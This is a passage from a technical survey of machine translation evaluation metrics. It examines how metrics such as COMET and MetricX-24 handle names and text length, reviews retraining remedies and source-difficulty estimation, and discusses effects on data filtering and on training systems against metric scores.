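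ACES has a separate category for text that should stay in the original language, based largely on song titles. The bad translation puts the title into German. In the 2023 results, converted to percentages, chrF scored the correct version higher in 98% of cases, COMET-22 in 91%, MetricX-23 in 90% and XCOMET-Ensemble in 89%. These metrics all use a reference, which contains the correct title. Among metrics that don't use a reference, the figures were 76% for CometKiwi, 73% for MetricX-23 and 57% for GEMBA-MQM. The category has only 100 cases, and ties count as failures, which lowers GEMBA-MQM's result because it often gives two translations the same score.

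Conia and colleagues tested whole systems. They trained three translation models on the same data, with and without a component that looks up names in Wikidata, a public database, and adds their translations to the input.

| Translation model | Names right, without and with lookup | COMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBART-50 | 12.2% → 39.1% | 79.8 → 79.7 | 36.1 → 44.1 |
| M2M-100 | 11.5% → 38.3% | 77.9 → 80.8 | 34.8 → 42.6 |
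| NLLB-200 | 17.9% → 41.1% | 81.9 → 84.6 | 39.5 → 51.8 |

For mBART-50, name accuracy tripled but COMET did not change. COMET rose by nearly 3 points for the other two models, so it is at least somewhat sensitive to names, but BLEU rose for all three. *HausaNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (2025) likewise reports similar COMET scores for three approaches, although Google's Gemini translated the names better. The competition scored systems by the harmonic mean of COMET and name accuracy, so a system with 90 on COMET and 10 on names gets only 18.

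The most direct result for the metrics of 2024 concerns a related problem. *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) compares scores for translations before and after someone inserted an error. XCOMET, MetricX-24 and versions of GEMBA reliably penalised mistranslated words, but COMET did not. No metric reliably penalised a wrong title or rank, such as a position at court. Titles and ranks are not names, but they too can be wrong in a fluent sentence.

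Kim and colleagues report that no metric detects a swapped name, but their test is hard to interpret. They changed names in the reference and left the translation alone. With one name swapped, the score rose in 38% of cases for xCOMET-XXL and 30% for MetricX-24-XXL. They count each rise as a failure, but a metric that checked the translation against the source, as they recommend, would ignore the faulty reference, and its score would move slightly up or down arbitrarily.

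The altered references may also differ from the originals in more than the names. The average chrF score rose by 43 points after the swap, although replacing a name in the reference should normally lower the score of a correct translation. In the published German example, the two versions are worded differently throughout. Until someone explains the rise in chrF, the result is weak evidence about names.

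### Counting names without checking them

A metric can miss wrong names without penalising names in general. For example, a metric that ignored names would miss every wrong one, but would give flawless translations the same score whether they contained no names or ten. A metric could also detect every wrong name and still deduct a little for each correct one.

The two faults could also occur together. By the earlier argument about regression, a network that can't distinguish right names from wrong ones may still lower the score for each name, in effect counting names without checking them. By contrast, the metric in *KoBE* (2020) does check them. It looks up the names in the source and the translation in Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of people, places and things, and calculates what share of the source's names also appear in the translation.

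The invented example below compares a metric that deducts half a point per name with one that checks names as KoBE does.

| Translation | Human penalty | Score from counting | Score from checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| One name, correct | 0 | −0.5 | 100% |
| Four names, all correct | 0 | −2.0 | 100% |
| Four names, one replaced by another name | 5 | −2.0 | 75% |
| Four names, one turned into an ordinary word | 5 | −1.5 | 75% |

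The counting metric rates the last translation above the flawless one in the second row. Systems do make errors like the one in that last translation. *Discourse Centric Evaluation of Machine Translation with a Densely Annotated Parallel Corpus* (2023) gives the example of a system that translated the Chinese name Mu Zi as "Wood". KoBE's developers also noticed that systems whose output contained fewer names usually translated worse, so among translations of the same source, a metric that penalised names would tend to favour the worse systems.

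Retraining a metric to notice wrong names could teach it to penalise names even when they are correct. In Amrhein and Sennrich's artificial data, every example contains a name or number, and every score is lower than the original's. With a penalty of 0.8, a network that couldn't distinguish the altered copies from the originals would fit the data best by deducting 0.4 from both. Their retrained COMET could partly distinguish them, but if it scored the copies about 0.4 below the originals, the best fit would still deduct 0.2 from the correct originals and 0.6 from the copies.

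Nobody has tested whether this happened. Amrhein and Sennrich checked that the retrained versions agreed with human scores as closely as the originals did, but they compared averages for whole systems, which would not reveal whether a metric lowered a translation's score because of names in the source.

### The missing experiment

Testing for a penalty on names requires pairs of sources that differ in little except their names. One pair could be "Maria Keller called Tom Brandt before lunch" and "The manager called her neighbour before lunch". Both have seven words, but networks often split an unfamiliar name into several tokens, so the sources in each pair should also have the same number of tokens. Professional translators would translate both sentences, and annotators would confirm that the translations were equally good. If a metric consistently scored the version with names lower, and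 the gap grew with the number of names, it would be penalising names. Running the source-only metric on the same pairs would show whether its network had learned from human scores to predict worse translations for texts with names.

The effect might be small. In the three sets of human references, the average penalty for name errors was 0.03 to 0.17 MQM points per segment, so a metric that simply deducted this average would lower its scores by less than a fifth of the penalty for a minor error. Machine translations may contain more name errors, and segments with many names would lose more points. If the score differences within pairs had a standard deviation of 1 point, estimating the average difference to within 0.05 points would take about 1,500 pairs.

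A test could also pair each translation with a copy that has one wrong name. A metric that counts names without checking them would give lower scores as the number of names rose, but would score both versions nearly the same.

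## Evidence from training data and retrained metrics

No one has shown that metrics penalize names, so no one has tried to train such a penalty out of one. For length, Zhang and colleagues searched the training data to find out why MetricX-24's scores fall on joined segments, then changed the training to see whether the scores would fall less.

### Long texts without errors are rare

Zhang and colleagues took WMT data with human MQM scores and joined consecutive segments, with their translations, into blocks of up to 500, 1,000 or 2,000 tokens. As the blocks got longer, a smaller share had a perfect human score of 0, and MetricX-24 likewise predicted 0 less often. They conclude that the network learned to associate length with errors because its training data contained too few long texts without errors.

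Human scores for any collection of imperfect translations would follow this pattern, because a longer text is less likely to be flawless. A metric that found every error would also predict fewer zeros for longer blocks. The match between predictions and human scores therefore shows only that a network could have learned to rely on length from such data, not that MetricX-24 does.

MetricX-24 also saw few texts as long as these blocks, whether flawless or not. Juraska and colleagues trained it on MQM scores from 2021 and 2022 and on DA scores up to 2022. They kept the 2023 scores, whose English–German segments are whole paragraphs, for testing. The blocks were therefore probably longer than nearly everything in the training data, and the network may have extended a trend learned from shorter texts. If so, long texts of any quality might help.

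Retraining a metric with long, flawless texts added to its training data would test the explanation directly. MetricX-24's artificial examples already include copies of reference translations with a perfect score of 0, and several references could easily be joined into one example. The references would need checking first, because WMT's annotators found errors in them too.

### Larger versions of the same metric

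Another possible cause is that the network is too small to separate length from quality. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the three public sizes of MetricX-24, all trained on the same data. They counted how often each size scored the shorter translation higher in the paraphrase pairs, where two equally good translations of a source differ in length.

| Size | Out of English (844 pairs) | Into English (915 pairs) |
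|---|---|---|
| Large | 51.6% | 49.6% |
| XL | 53.8% | 50.5% |
| XXL | 54.7% | 51.1% |

Larger networks did not do better, and they did slightly worse for translations out of English, but the differences are small. With 844 independent pairs, an unbiased metric would usually fall between 46.6% and 53.4%, so the Large version shows no clear bias that extra capacity could have corrected.

Zhang and colleagues also point to substantial biases in single languages. Of the 60 results for individual languages, 27 differ from 50% by more than 5 percentage points. But each result is based on only 66 to 108 pairs, so chance alone would produce about 21 differences of that size.

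A more serious problem is that the size test used paraphrases, not the joined segments on which the drop occurs. A larger network might reduce that drop without changing how it ranks paraphrases, so it is too strong to conclude that the test rules out underfitting. The argument about regression also doesn't predict that size alone would help. A larger network should come closer to the best possible predictor, but that predictor also relies on length wherever it can't detect the errors.

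### Training on errors per unit of length

The retraining experiment is better evidence. It changes what the network has to predict:

1. Divide each human penalty by the length of the segment. The result is the *error density*.
2. Train the network to predict the density.
3. When scoring a new translation, multiply the predicted density by the length, which turns it back into an ordinary penalty.

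For example, a 50-token translation with one major error has a penalty of 5, and a 200-token translation with four has a penalty of 20. Both have a density of 0.1 per token, so the network no longer has to predict a larger number for the longer text.

Zhang and colleagues retrained a reference-free MetricX model in this way and repeated the joined-segment experiment. The length effect shrank for passages of more than three segments. They do not claim any improvement for shorter passages, so their summary that the change "effectively decouples error prediction from sequence length" overstates the result.

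Agreement with human scores hardly changed. The table gives soft pairwise accuracy, which compares whole systems, and Acc-23, the pairwise accuracy from WMT's 2023 task.

| Test data | Soft pairwise accuracy: original | Retrained | Acc-23: original | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 86.89 | 87.76 | 58.81 | 58.87 |
| Blocks of up to 500 tokens | 87.22 | 87.66 | 66.38 | 65.45 |
| Blocks of up to 1,000 tokens | 86.62 | 86.57 | 71.55 | 70.67 |
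| Blocks of up to 2,000 tokens | 85.86 | 84.70 | 74.53 | 73.09 |

The largest loss is 1.44 points, on the longest blocks, where one might expect a length correction to help. But both measures compare translations of the same sources, so they can't show whether a metric scores short and long sources more consistently. A pooled comparison across texts of different lengths would be more relevant.

It is odd that the retraining worked at all. The network can tell how long a text is, so length is part of its input *x*. For a perfect learner,

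length × E[penalty / length | *x*] = E[penalty | *x*]

and the division and multiplication cancel out. The retrained metric should then give the same scores as the original. Since it didn't, at least one of the two networks must have been some way from the best predictor.

Two practical differences could explain the change. First, squared error on the density equals squared error on the penalty divided by the square of the length, so a one-point error in the penalty counts 100 times as much on a 20-token text as on a 200-token one. Second, the retrained network doesn't have to learn how penalties grow with length, because the multiplication in step 3 accounts for it. This may make the network more reliable on texts longer than its training examples.

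Dividing the scores by length gives a long text with a few errors a target close to zero. It does not make flawless long texts more common, since a score is zero after division only if it was zero before. The experiment therefore supports the general claim that the training causes part of the length effect, but not the more specific claim that a lack of flawless long texts causes it.

The multiplication also limits what this method can achieve. Suppose the network predicts 0.4 penalty points per 100 tokens for a correct passage of any length.

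| Length of passage | Predicted density (per 100 tokens) | Final penalty | Density needed to keep the penalty at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| 300 tokens | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.13 |
| 500 tokens | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.08 |

The penalty rises by 1.6 points, or 6.4 on the 100-point scale, which is within the 4.0 to 8.0 points that the original MetricX-24 lost. The final score stays level only if the predicted density is exactly zero or falls in proportion as the text grows.

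The same step could introduce a bias against wordier translations. If two paraphrases of 300 and 330 tokens both get a density of 0.4 per 100 tokens, their penalties are 1.20 and 1.32, so the shorter one scores better. Zhang and colleagues report no paraphrase test of the retrained metric. They present the method as a way to diagnose the cause and keep the ordinary MQM penalty as their measure of quality.

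### What other changes to training could remove

Several other methods act on different parts of the problem. Most were developed for other purposes, and researchers have tested only one for a length effect.

| Change to training | What it could reduce | Tested for length? |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty per unit of length | Growth of the penalty in long texts | Yes, on joined segments |
| Annotated texts of several lengths, for an LLM judge | Missed errors in long texts | Yes, by counting errors |
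| Average scores for joined segments | Growth of the target with length | No |
| Pairs of translations of one source | Guessing from the source alone | No |
| Artificial bad translations | Failure to notice missing or unrelated content | No |
| Extra tasks that require both texts | Judging the translation without the source | No |

The LLM judge in the second row is the version of GPT-4o that Domhan and Zhu retrained. They did not test it on flawless passages, so it is unknown whether the retraining stops false alarms from adding up.

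Ul Haq, Osuji and colleagues (2025), in *Long-context Reference-based MT Quality Estimation*, retrained COMET on joined segments, giving each joined text the average of its segments' scores, weighted by character count. If a segment of 60 characters scores 90 and its neighbour of 180 characters scores 70, the joined text scores 75. Joining two perfect segments gives a perfect score, and on average the target score doesn't fall as texts grow. Unlike the density method, this one doesn't reintroduce length in a later step, so it looks like a more complete remedy for the joined-segment drop.

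The published results can't confirm this. The average correlation with human scores rose from 0.41 to 0.74, but Ul Haq and colleagues drew the test data at random from the same collection as the training data and joined its segments in the same way. On English–Russian MQM scores, the correlation rose from 0.08 to 0.87, a suspiciously large gain that might mean the training and test texts overlapped. They acknowledge that the method needs testing on standard benchmarks. Memory limits also kept them to two segments per training example, while the density method began to help only with more than three.

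### Training on pairs of translations

A network that only has to choose the better of two translations of the same source gains nothing from guessing how hard the source is. Moosa, Zhang and Yin (2024), in *MT-Ranker*, built a metric of this type. It reads a source and two translations together and predicts which translation is better. They trained it without human scores, in three stages:

1. The network reads a sentence in one language and two in another, and learns to choose the one that follows from it.
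2. It learns to tell a reference translation from a machine translation.
3. It learns to choose between machine translations that an untrained metric has ranked, and between references and damaged copies.

A metric trained without human scores agreed with human judgments slightly better than CometKiwi did on MQM data from 2022, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.277 against 0.259. That metric can't have learned from human scores that long sources tend to get larger penalties.

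The network could still use relative length as a cue. Moosa and colleagues made some of the damaged copies by deleting 15% of the words, so in those pairs the shorter translation is always the worse one. The network could learn to notice missing content, or just to choose the longer text. Its results on ACES don't show which it learned. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.97 on omissions and 0.65 on additions, but CometKiwi, which was trained differently, had a similar gap (0.83 and 0.36). The paraphrase test would be a natural way to check, but Moosa and colleagues did not run anything like it.

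A practical drawback is that the metric can't score a translation by itself. Comparing 20 systems on one source takes 190 separate decisions.

Tan and Monz (2025), in *ReMedy*, keep the training on pairs but produce a score for each translation. Their main training loss is

loss = −log σ(*r*⁺ − *r*⁻ − *m*)

where *r*⁺ is the score of the translation that people rated higher, *r*⁻ is the score of the other one, and *m* is the difference between the two human ratings. The function σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

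Source length drops out because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Ignoring *m*, scores of 2 and 1 give a loss of −log σ(1), or 0.31. If the network lowers both scores by 1.5 because the source is long, they become 0.5 and −0.5, but the difference is still 1 and the loss is still 0.31. Under squared error, however, lowering both scores for a long source usually reduces the loss.

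But the loss doesn't discourage such a shift either. Tan and Monz had a related problem in their first experiments, where scores for all inputs kept rising, to an average of 17.2, because the loss depended only on differences between scores. They added a penalty for scores above 3 or below −3, which brought the average down to 1.3. Within that range, long sources could still score lower than short ones by accident. Training on pairs removes the incentive to learn a penalty for long sources, but it doesn't guarantee that scores will stay level on the joined passages.

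ReMedy was designed to cope with inconsistent human ratings, and its paper reports no test for length effects. With the same pretrained encoder as COMET, ReMedy ranked 85.8% of system pairs correctly on the 2022 MQM data, against 82.8% for COMET. At the segment level, ReMedy scored 55.4% and COMET 54.5%. Neither measure changes when a metric raises or lowers the scores of all translations of a source by the same amount, so removing a source penalty can't directly account for the improvement.

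### Artificial examples and the changes in MetricX-25

The artificial training examples in MetricX-24 address the network's failure to detect errors, which is what makes guessing useful. One kind pairs a source with a fluent translation of something else, about as long as the correct reference. The network can't reject such a translation by its length, so it has to compare meanings. On a test of such cases, a version trained in its second stage only on MQM scores ranked the real translation higher 81% of the time. Adding DA scores raised this to 92%, and adding both DA scores and artificial examples raised it to 99%, so the artificial examples account for only part of the improvement. All these versions also had a reference to compare with.

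Juraska and colleagues used few of these examples, one of each kind per 100 real ones in the first stage of training and one per 5,000 in the second. They also prepared examples in which the translation appears twice in a row, scored 25, the worst possible, but left them out because the network already recognised such cases. Leaving them out may have helped, because they would have linked double length with the worst score.

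The examples with missing sentences teach the network that a translation can be too short, which should, if anything, counter a bias towards shorter translations. But MetricX-24 was trained on such examples and still showed a length effect on both the paraphrases and the joined passages. The artificial examples may have reduced the effect without removing it, but no one has measured it on either set with and without them.

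Removing the 25-point cap in MetricX-25 probably makes its scores depend more on length, because the predicted penalty for a very long text can keep growing. Juraska and colleagues expect the change to improve agreement with MQM scores on long segments, which is sensible if the goal is to predict summed penalties.

The label that sets which kind of score MetricX-25 predicts could be more useful. The network learned to predict MQM scores from summed penalties and ESA scores from DA ratings, which are not sums. One could score the joined passages twice, changing only the label. If the scores fell much less with the ESA label, the summing of penalties would be a likely cause of the difference. This comparison would need no retraining, but Juraska and colleagues do not report one.

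### Making a metric use both texts

Behnke and colleagues worked on a related fault, that a reference-free metric may judge the translation without checking it against the source. They compared four ways of retraining MonoTransQuest:

- **A second language pair.** The network also learns from Romanian–English data, where neither text alone predicts the score well.
- **Matching.** It also learns to tell real pairs of sentences from pairs in which the translation belongs to another source.
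- **An adversary.** An extra part of the network tries to predict the score from the translation alone, and training changes the shared layers so that it fails.
- **Reweighting.** A separate translation-only model predicts the scores first, and examples that it predicts well count for less in training.

The table shows correlations with DA scores. The "translation only" columns show the correlation when the metric was tested without the source, so a lower number there suggests that the metric relies more on the source.

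| Training | English–German: both texts | Translation only | English–Chinese: both texts | Translation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Second language pair | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Matching | 0.42 | −0.08 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Adversary | 0.21 | −0.09 | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| Reweighting | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

The original English–German metric performed slightly better without the source than with it. Matching and the adversary both made the metric depend less on the translation alone. Matching gave the best balance between this and performance, while the adversary made the English–German metric perform much worse. Behnke and colleagues suggest that features of the translation itself, such as its grammar, are real evidence of its quality, and that the adversary removes this evidence along with the shortcut.

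A metric that has learned to spot mismatched pairs may treat a missing source as a mismatch, which would lower the translation-only figures without making the metric better at checking meaning. A test on Romanian–English is more convincing because it includes many fluent translations with the wrong meaning. After training with the matching task, the English–German metric's correlation on this test rose from 0.38 to 0.56, although it had not been trained on Romanian. The English–Chinese metric's correlation rose only from 0.49 to 0.52.

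None of this shows that the retrained metrics depend less on length. Training a metric to recognize whether a translation matches its source could even teach it a new length cue, because it could identify a forty-word translation of a ten-word source as a mismatch from length alone. MetricX-24 avoids that problem by using unrelated translations that are similar in length to the reference.

The four methods also do little to stop metrics from predicting scores from the source alone. Behnke and colleagues set aside the Russian–English data, where such predictions worked well, and recommended collecting a new dataset. An adversary given only the source might work better than theirs, since the source contains no information about the grammar or accuracy of a particular translation. But it would still make the metric worse at predicting summed penalties, because those are larger for long texts.

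## Uses that need source difficulty and uses that it distorts

An adversary that stopped a metric from predicting scores from the source would remove information that some people want. A company with a large archive may want to know which texts a machine will translate badly before paying for the translations. Competition organisers may want texts on which good systems still make mistakes.

Length has long been used for such purposes. Before neural networks became dominant, quality estimation systems combined hand-picked features, and source word count was a standard one. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* cites researchers who used length to predict how much time people need to translate a sentence and others who used it to order training examples from easy to hard.

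### Predicting quality before translating

In *PreQuEL*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2022) trained networks to predict a translation's DA score from the source alone. For each language pair, they had 7,000 training sentences from Wikipedia, all translated by one system. They compared the networks with a baseline that ranked shorter sentences higher, and with TransQuest, a reference-free metric that also receives the translation. The table gives correlations with human scores.

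| Predictor | English–German | Estonian–English |
|---|---|---|
| Source length | 0.135 | 0.050 |
| Source-only network | 0.196 | 0.602 |
| Source-only network, also trained to predict three metrics' scores | 0.336 | not tested |
| TransQuest, with the translation | 0.381 | 0.767 |

On Estonian–English, length was almost useless and the network still reached 0.602, so it must have relied on something else. Edits to the English sources also suggest that it uses more than length. Deleting random words shortened the sentences, but the average predicted score fell from 73.77 to 73.15. Reordering the words as Yoda would in *Star Wars* lowered it by 0.85. Replacing one person's name with another changed it by only about 0.03, but this doesn't test whether the number of names matters, because that number stayed the same.

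The correlations reported by Don-Yehiya and colleagues don't show that their English–German network overestimates the importance of length, as they conclude. The network's predictions correlated with length at −0.29, and the human scores at −0.13. But the network's correlation with human scores was 0.377 on development data, so by the earlier formula, a calibrated predictor would have correlated with length at about −0.1305 / 0.377 = −0.35. The network does seem to overestimate the importance of the depth of a sentence's grammatical tree, since its predictions correlated with depth at −0.22 and the formula gives about −0.1.

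Difficulty also depends on the target language. Human scores for German and Chinese translations of the same English sentences correlated at only 0.08. A network's predictions of the German scores correlated with the actual scores at 0.377 when it was trained on German scores, and at 0.140 when it was trained on Chinese scores. Changing the translation system mattered less. A network trained on COMET scores for one English–German system reached a correlation of 0.652 on that system and 0.610 on a second one.

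### How far trained estimators beat a word count

*Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* retrained the source-only metric on more data and tested it on WMT24. The metric's within-system correlation with ESA scores was 0.182, compared with 0.121 for source length. The gap was smaller with MQM scores, at 0.246 against 0.222. Two language models, GPT-4o and Command A, were asked to rate how much skill each text would take to translate, and both did worse than a word count on ESA and MQM.

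The researchers also selected the hardest quarter of the texts by several methods and looked up the human scores of their translations.

| How the texts were selected | ESA: average score | ESA: perfect translations | MQM: average score | MQM: perfect translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 84.4 | 21.0% | −2.5 | 58.8% |
| Longest | 82.7 | 14.1% | −4.5 | 43.6% |
| Retrained source-only metric | 79.1 | 12.1% | −5.1 | 39.6% |
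| XCOMET scores of four systems' translations | 78.3 | 13.3% | −4.4 | 43.8% |
| Lowest average human scores | 74.9 | 13.3% | −6.6 | 32.7% |

The last row shows the largest possible drop in the average score, because the texts were selected using the human scores. Under ESA, choosing the longest texts achieved 18% of that drop, and the source-only metric achieved 56%. Under MQM, the figures were 49% and 63%. Word count again does much better under MQM, where the score is a sum of penalties.

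The trained estimator's advantage is less reliable within single domains. By MQM scores, the longest texts were harder than the ones it chose in both the news domain (−3.3 against −2.7) and the literary domain (−5.2 against −4.9). The estimator did better on social media and speech. By ESA scores, the longest speech transcripts were slightly easier than random ones.

Length is a large part of what the estimator uses, but not all of it. Its scores have a correlation of −0.66 with source length, so a linear fit on length explains 44% (0.66²) of their variance. The rest can matter a good deal for a single text. The paper's examples of difficult sources include "City get a nice easy draw at home", while its easy examples include a longer passage of four short, simple sentences about a bill in Congress.

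### Choosing harder texts for WMT25

The WMT24 test set was too easy, with the best system for each language nearly always scoring between 90 and 100 on the ESA scale. For the next year's task, described in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) selected documents with a version of the source-only metric that was also trained on the 2024 scores. They scored each paragraph, averaged the scores over the document, and kept the documents with the worst averages. They then read the selected texts and removed garbled ones. For speech, they discarded 90% of the sampled video clips, checked the rest by hand, and kept about a third of those.

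Averaging over paragraphs keeps a document from counting as hard merely because it has many paragraphs, although long paragraphs could still make it count as harder. The organisers also aimed for about 9,000 words per domain and 100 words per segment, which limits how much a preference for long texts can affect the selection. A selection that fixes only the number of texts has no such limit and can give annotators far more words to annotate.

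The 2025 texts did prove harder, and even the best system often scored below 90. It isn't clear how much of this was due to the organisers selecting texts by difficulty, because the languages and text lengths changed too. Literary texts, which were too few to select from, scored highest. Speech scored lowest, but it also did in 2024, before the organisers used this selection.

A selected test set might also be unfair to some systems. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* found that the estimator's predictions matched the human scores for ONLINE-B, a commercial system, unusually well and those for Gemini 1.5 Pro unusually badly. A test set built with this estimator could therefore be harder for ONLINE-B than for Gemini, though the difference may be due to chance.

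### Weighting metrics by the kind of source

Another possible use is deciding which metric to trust. Zhang, Vasselli and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Meta-Metrics*, combined the scores of metrics such as BLEU, COMET and MetricX-24, with weights that depended on the source. They used vectors from a multilingual encoder to sort source sentences into six groups by meaning, but the groups differed mainly in sentence length and domain. BLEU was the most useful metric in the group with the shortest sentences (a median of 7 tokens), and COMET was the most useful in the group with the longest (a median of 66 tokens, mostly literary).

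On WMT25 data for four language pairs, the best method, a small neural network, did no better with a separate network for each of the six groups than with one network per language pair. Pairwise accuracy was 0.576 either way, and soft pairwise accuracy fell from 0.784 to 0.782. Letting the weights vary with the source raised the pairwise accuracy of a simple weighted sum from 0.481 to 0.563, but COMET alone scored 0.562.

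Under both measures, the method could gain only by judging the translations better, not by learning which group is harder.

### Where the source term cancels

A simple model of a metric's score separates the harmless uses from the harmful ones. For a source *x* and a translation *y*, let

score = *q*(*x*, *y*) + *d*(*x*) + *w*(*x*, *y*)

where *q* is the quality of the translation, *d* is an amount that depends only on the source, and *w* is the metric's preference for translations that are short or long for their source. The source term *d* cancels when a metric ranks translations of one source or compares systems on the same test set, but *w* can remain. In most of the other uses below, the scores belong to different sources and nothing removes *d*.

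| Use | Source term *d* | Relative-length term *w* |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking translations of one source | cancels | remains |
| Comparing systems on the same test set | cancels | remains if one system is wordier |
| Filtering training data with a fixed threshold | remains | remains |
| Sending low-scoring segments to human review | remains | remains |
| Comparing averages from different test sets | remains | remains |
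| Training a system on metric scores | cancels if each reward is relative to other translations of the same source | remains |

Real metrics don't fit the model exactly. In the earlier invented example with an imperfect error signal, the signal lowered the score by 2.2 points on a short source and 2.9 on a long one. A detected error in a long text then lowers a system's average more than one in a short text, even though any fixed penalty for long texts has cancelled.

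### A filtering example

Developers often train translation systems on text collected from the web. Many of the supposed translations in it are bad, so developers use a reference-free metric to pick out the good ones. The WMT25 organisers computed CometKiwi scores for all the parallel text they recommended for training, so that participants could filter it.

In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang and colleagues found that MetricX-24's score fell by 4.0 to 8.0 points out of 100 when a supposedly flawless passage grew from one segment to five. Suppose the drop is 6 points, a flawless one-segment translation scores 92, and a training-data filter keeps everything that scores 87 or higher. The filter would discard the five-segment passage, which scores 86. It would keep a one-segment translation with a minor error, because such an error lowers the score by only 4 points on this scale, to 88.

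Scores for flawless translations also vary. If they follow a normal distribution around 92 and 86 with a standard deviation of 4, and the collection holds equal numbers of both kinds, the filter has these effects:

| Minimum score | One-segment texts kept | Five-segment texts kept | Five-segment share of what is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87 | 89% | 40% | 31% |
| 92 | 50% | 7% | 12% |
| 96 | 16% | 0.6% | 4% |

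The penalty is 6 points in every row, but a stricter filter removes a larger share of the long texts. Developers do use strict filters; for example, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) kept 80,000 of 10 million examples, less than 1%, in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*.

Long texts are more likely to contain an error somewhere, but that is a weak defence of the filter, because they also provide more to learn from. One minor error in a five-segment passage does no more damage than one among five separate segments, yet the filter may discard the whole passage, whereas it would discard at most one of the separate segments. Keeping the same percentage of texts in each length group would avoid this, but it would keep too many bad translations if the long texts in the collection really were worse.

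Nobody appears to have measured how such a length effect affects a translation system trained on filtered data. Zhang and colleagues warn that it could carry over into data selection, but they trained no translation systems. The closest evidence concerns filtering as a whole and is favourable. Pombal and colleagues trained a small language model, Gemma 2B, on the examples that CometKiwi scored highest and compared it with the same model trained on random examples. For English–Chinese, BLEU rose from 21.7 to 26.2 and chrF from 24.4 to 26.6. Neither metric is trained on human scores, so a bias shared with CometKiwi is unlikely to explain the gain. Because the comparison was with random selection, it doesn't show whether a filter without the length effect would have done better still.

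Some developers now deliberately include source difficulty in their filters. In *Reasoning about In-Context Samples for Machine-Translation*, Bouthors, Crego and Yvon (2026) removed examples below a CometKiwi threshold and ranked the rest by the squared CometKiwi score multiplied by a source-only metric's difficulty prediction. This ranking favours sources that are hard but well translated. It may also offset part of CometKiwi's penalty for hard sources, but only for examples that pass the threshold.

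### Human review and comparisons between test sets

An agency that sends low-scoring translations to an editor wants to find errors, so a term that reflects the real risk of error can help. Predicting quality before translation serves the same purpose. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested how well their networks could pick out sentences whose translations would score above 70, roughly the level at which a translation preserves the meaning. The networks did better than random scores.

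However, the time editors need depends on the number of words. In the earlier example, 20% of short translations and 60% of long ones contain a major error. If short translations have 20 words and long ones have 200, an editor who can check 1,000 words will find, on average, 3 translations with major errors among 5 long ones, or 10 among 50 short ones. A metric that sends the long texts first correctly identifies which individual texts are riskier but uses the editor's time poorly. The problem is worse if the metric also penalizes long texts more than their real risk justifies.

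Comparing averages from different test sets is misleading even when every score is accurate. When *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* selected the hardest quarter of WMT24 with the source-only metric, the average human score fell from 84.4 to 79.1, although the systems and their translations were the same. A metric with a similar source term would probably exaggerate the drop, because the selection picks the texts for which that term is lowest. A company could be misled in the same way if it compares its average score on contracts with its average on product descriptions and concludes that its system is bad at contracts.

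### Choosing translations and training on scores

A metric's preference for shorter or longer translations still affects its choice among candidate translations of one source. In the paraphrase experiment, MetricX-24 scored the shorter of two equally good translations higher in 56.4% of pairs out of English. The effect grows with the number of candidates. If scores and lengths follow a joint normal distribution, 56.4% corresponds to a correlation of about −0.20 between them. The best-scoring of two equally good candidates would then be 0.11 standard deviations shorter than average, and the best-scoring of twenty would be 0.37 shorter. If the standard deviation is 5% of the average length, the best-scoring of twenty would be about 2% shorter than average, which few readers would notice. The effect should be smaller when candidates differ in quality, because quality then determines more of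 the choices.

Training on metric scores could have a larger effect, since each round starts from a system that the previous round has already shifted. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a WMT25 entrant, was trained with GRPO on scores from XCOMET and an LLM judge. GRPO generates several translations of a source and rewards each according to how far its score exceeds their average. Subtracting the average removes any part of the score that depends only on the source, but not the effect of relative length.

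Automatic metrics, including another version of XCOMET, ranked that system first in all but one language pair. Human annotators ranked it lower in most of those pairs, for example between 8th and 12th for English–Japanese. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that training on metrics may explain the gap. Pombal and colleagues found a similar distortion without any training. When they used COMET to choose among 20 candidates for each English–Chinese source, the average COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4, while chrF fell from 43.2 to 39.8.

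These results show that a system can improve more on a metric than in other respects, but they don't show that length is the reason, because any other feature that a metric overrates would have the same effect. The evidence about length is stronger for chatbots. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a reward based only on length reproduced much of the improvement from training on a learned reward. The length of a translation can vary less than that of a chatbot's answer, so the effect should be weaker in translation, but no published experiment seems to have measured it. One could train the same system with and without a correction for relative length and have people compare the two sets of translations for omissions and padding.
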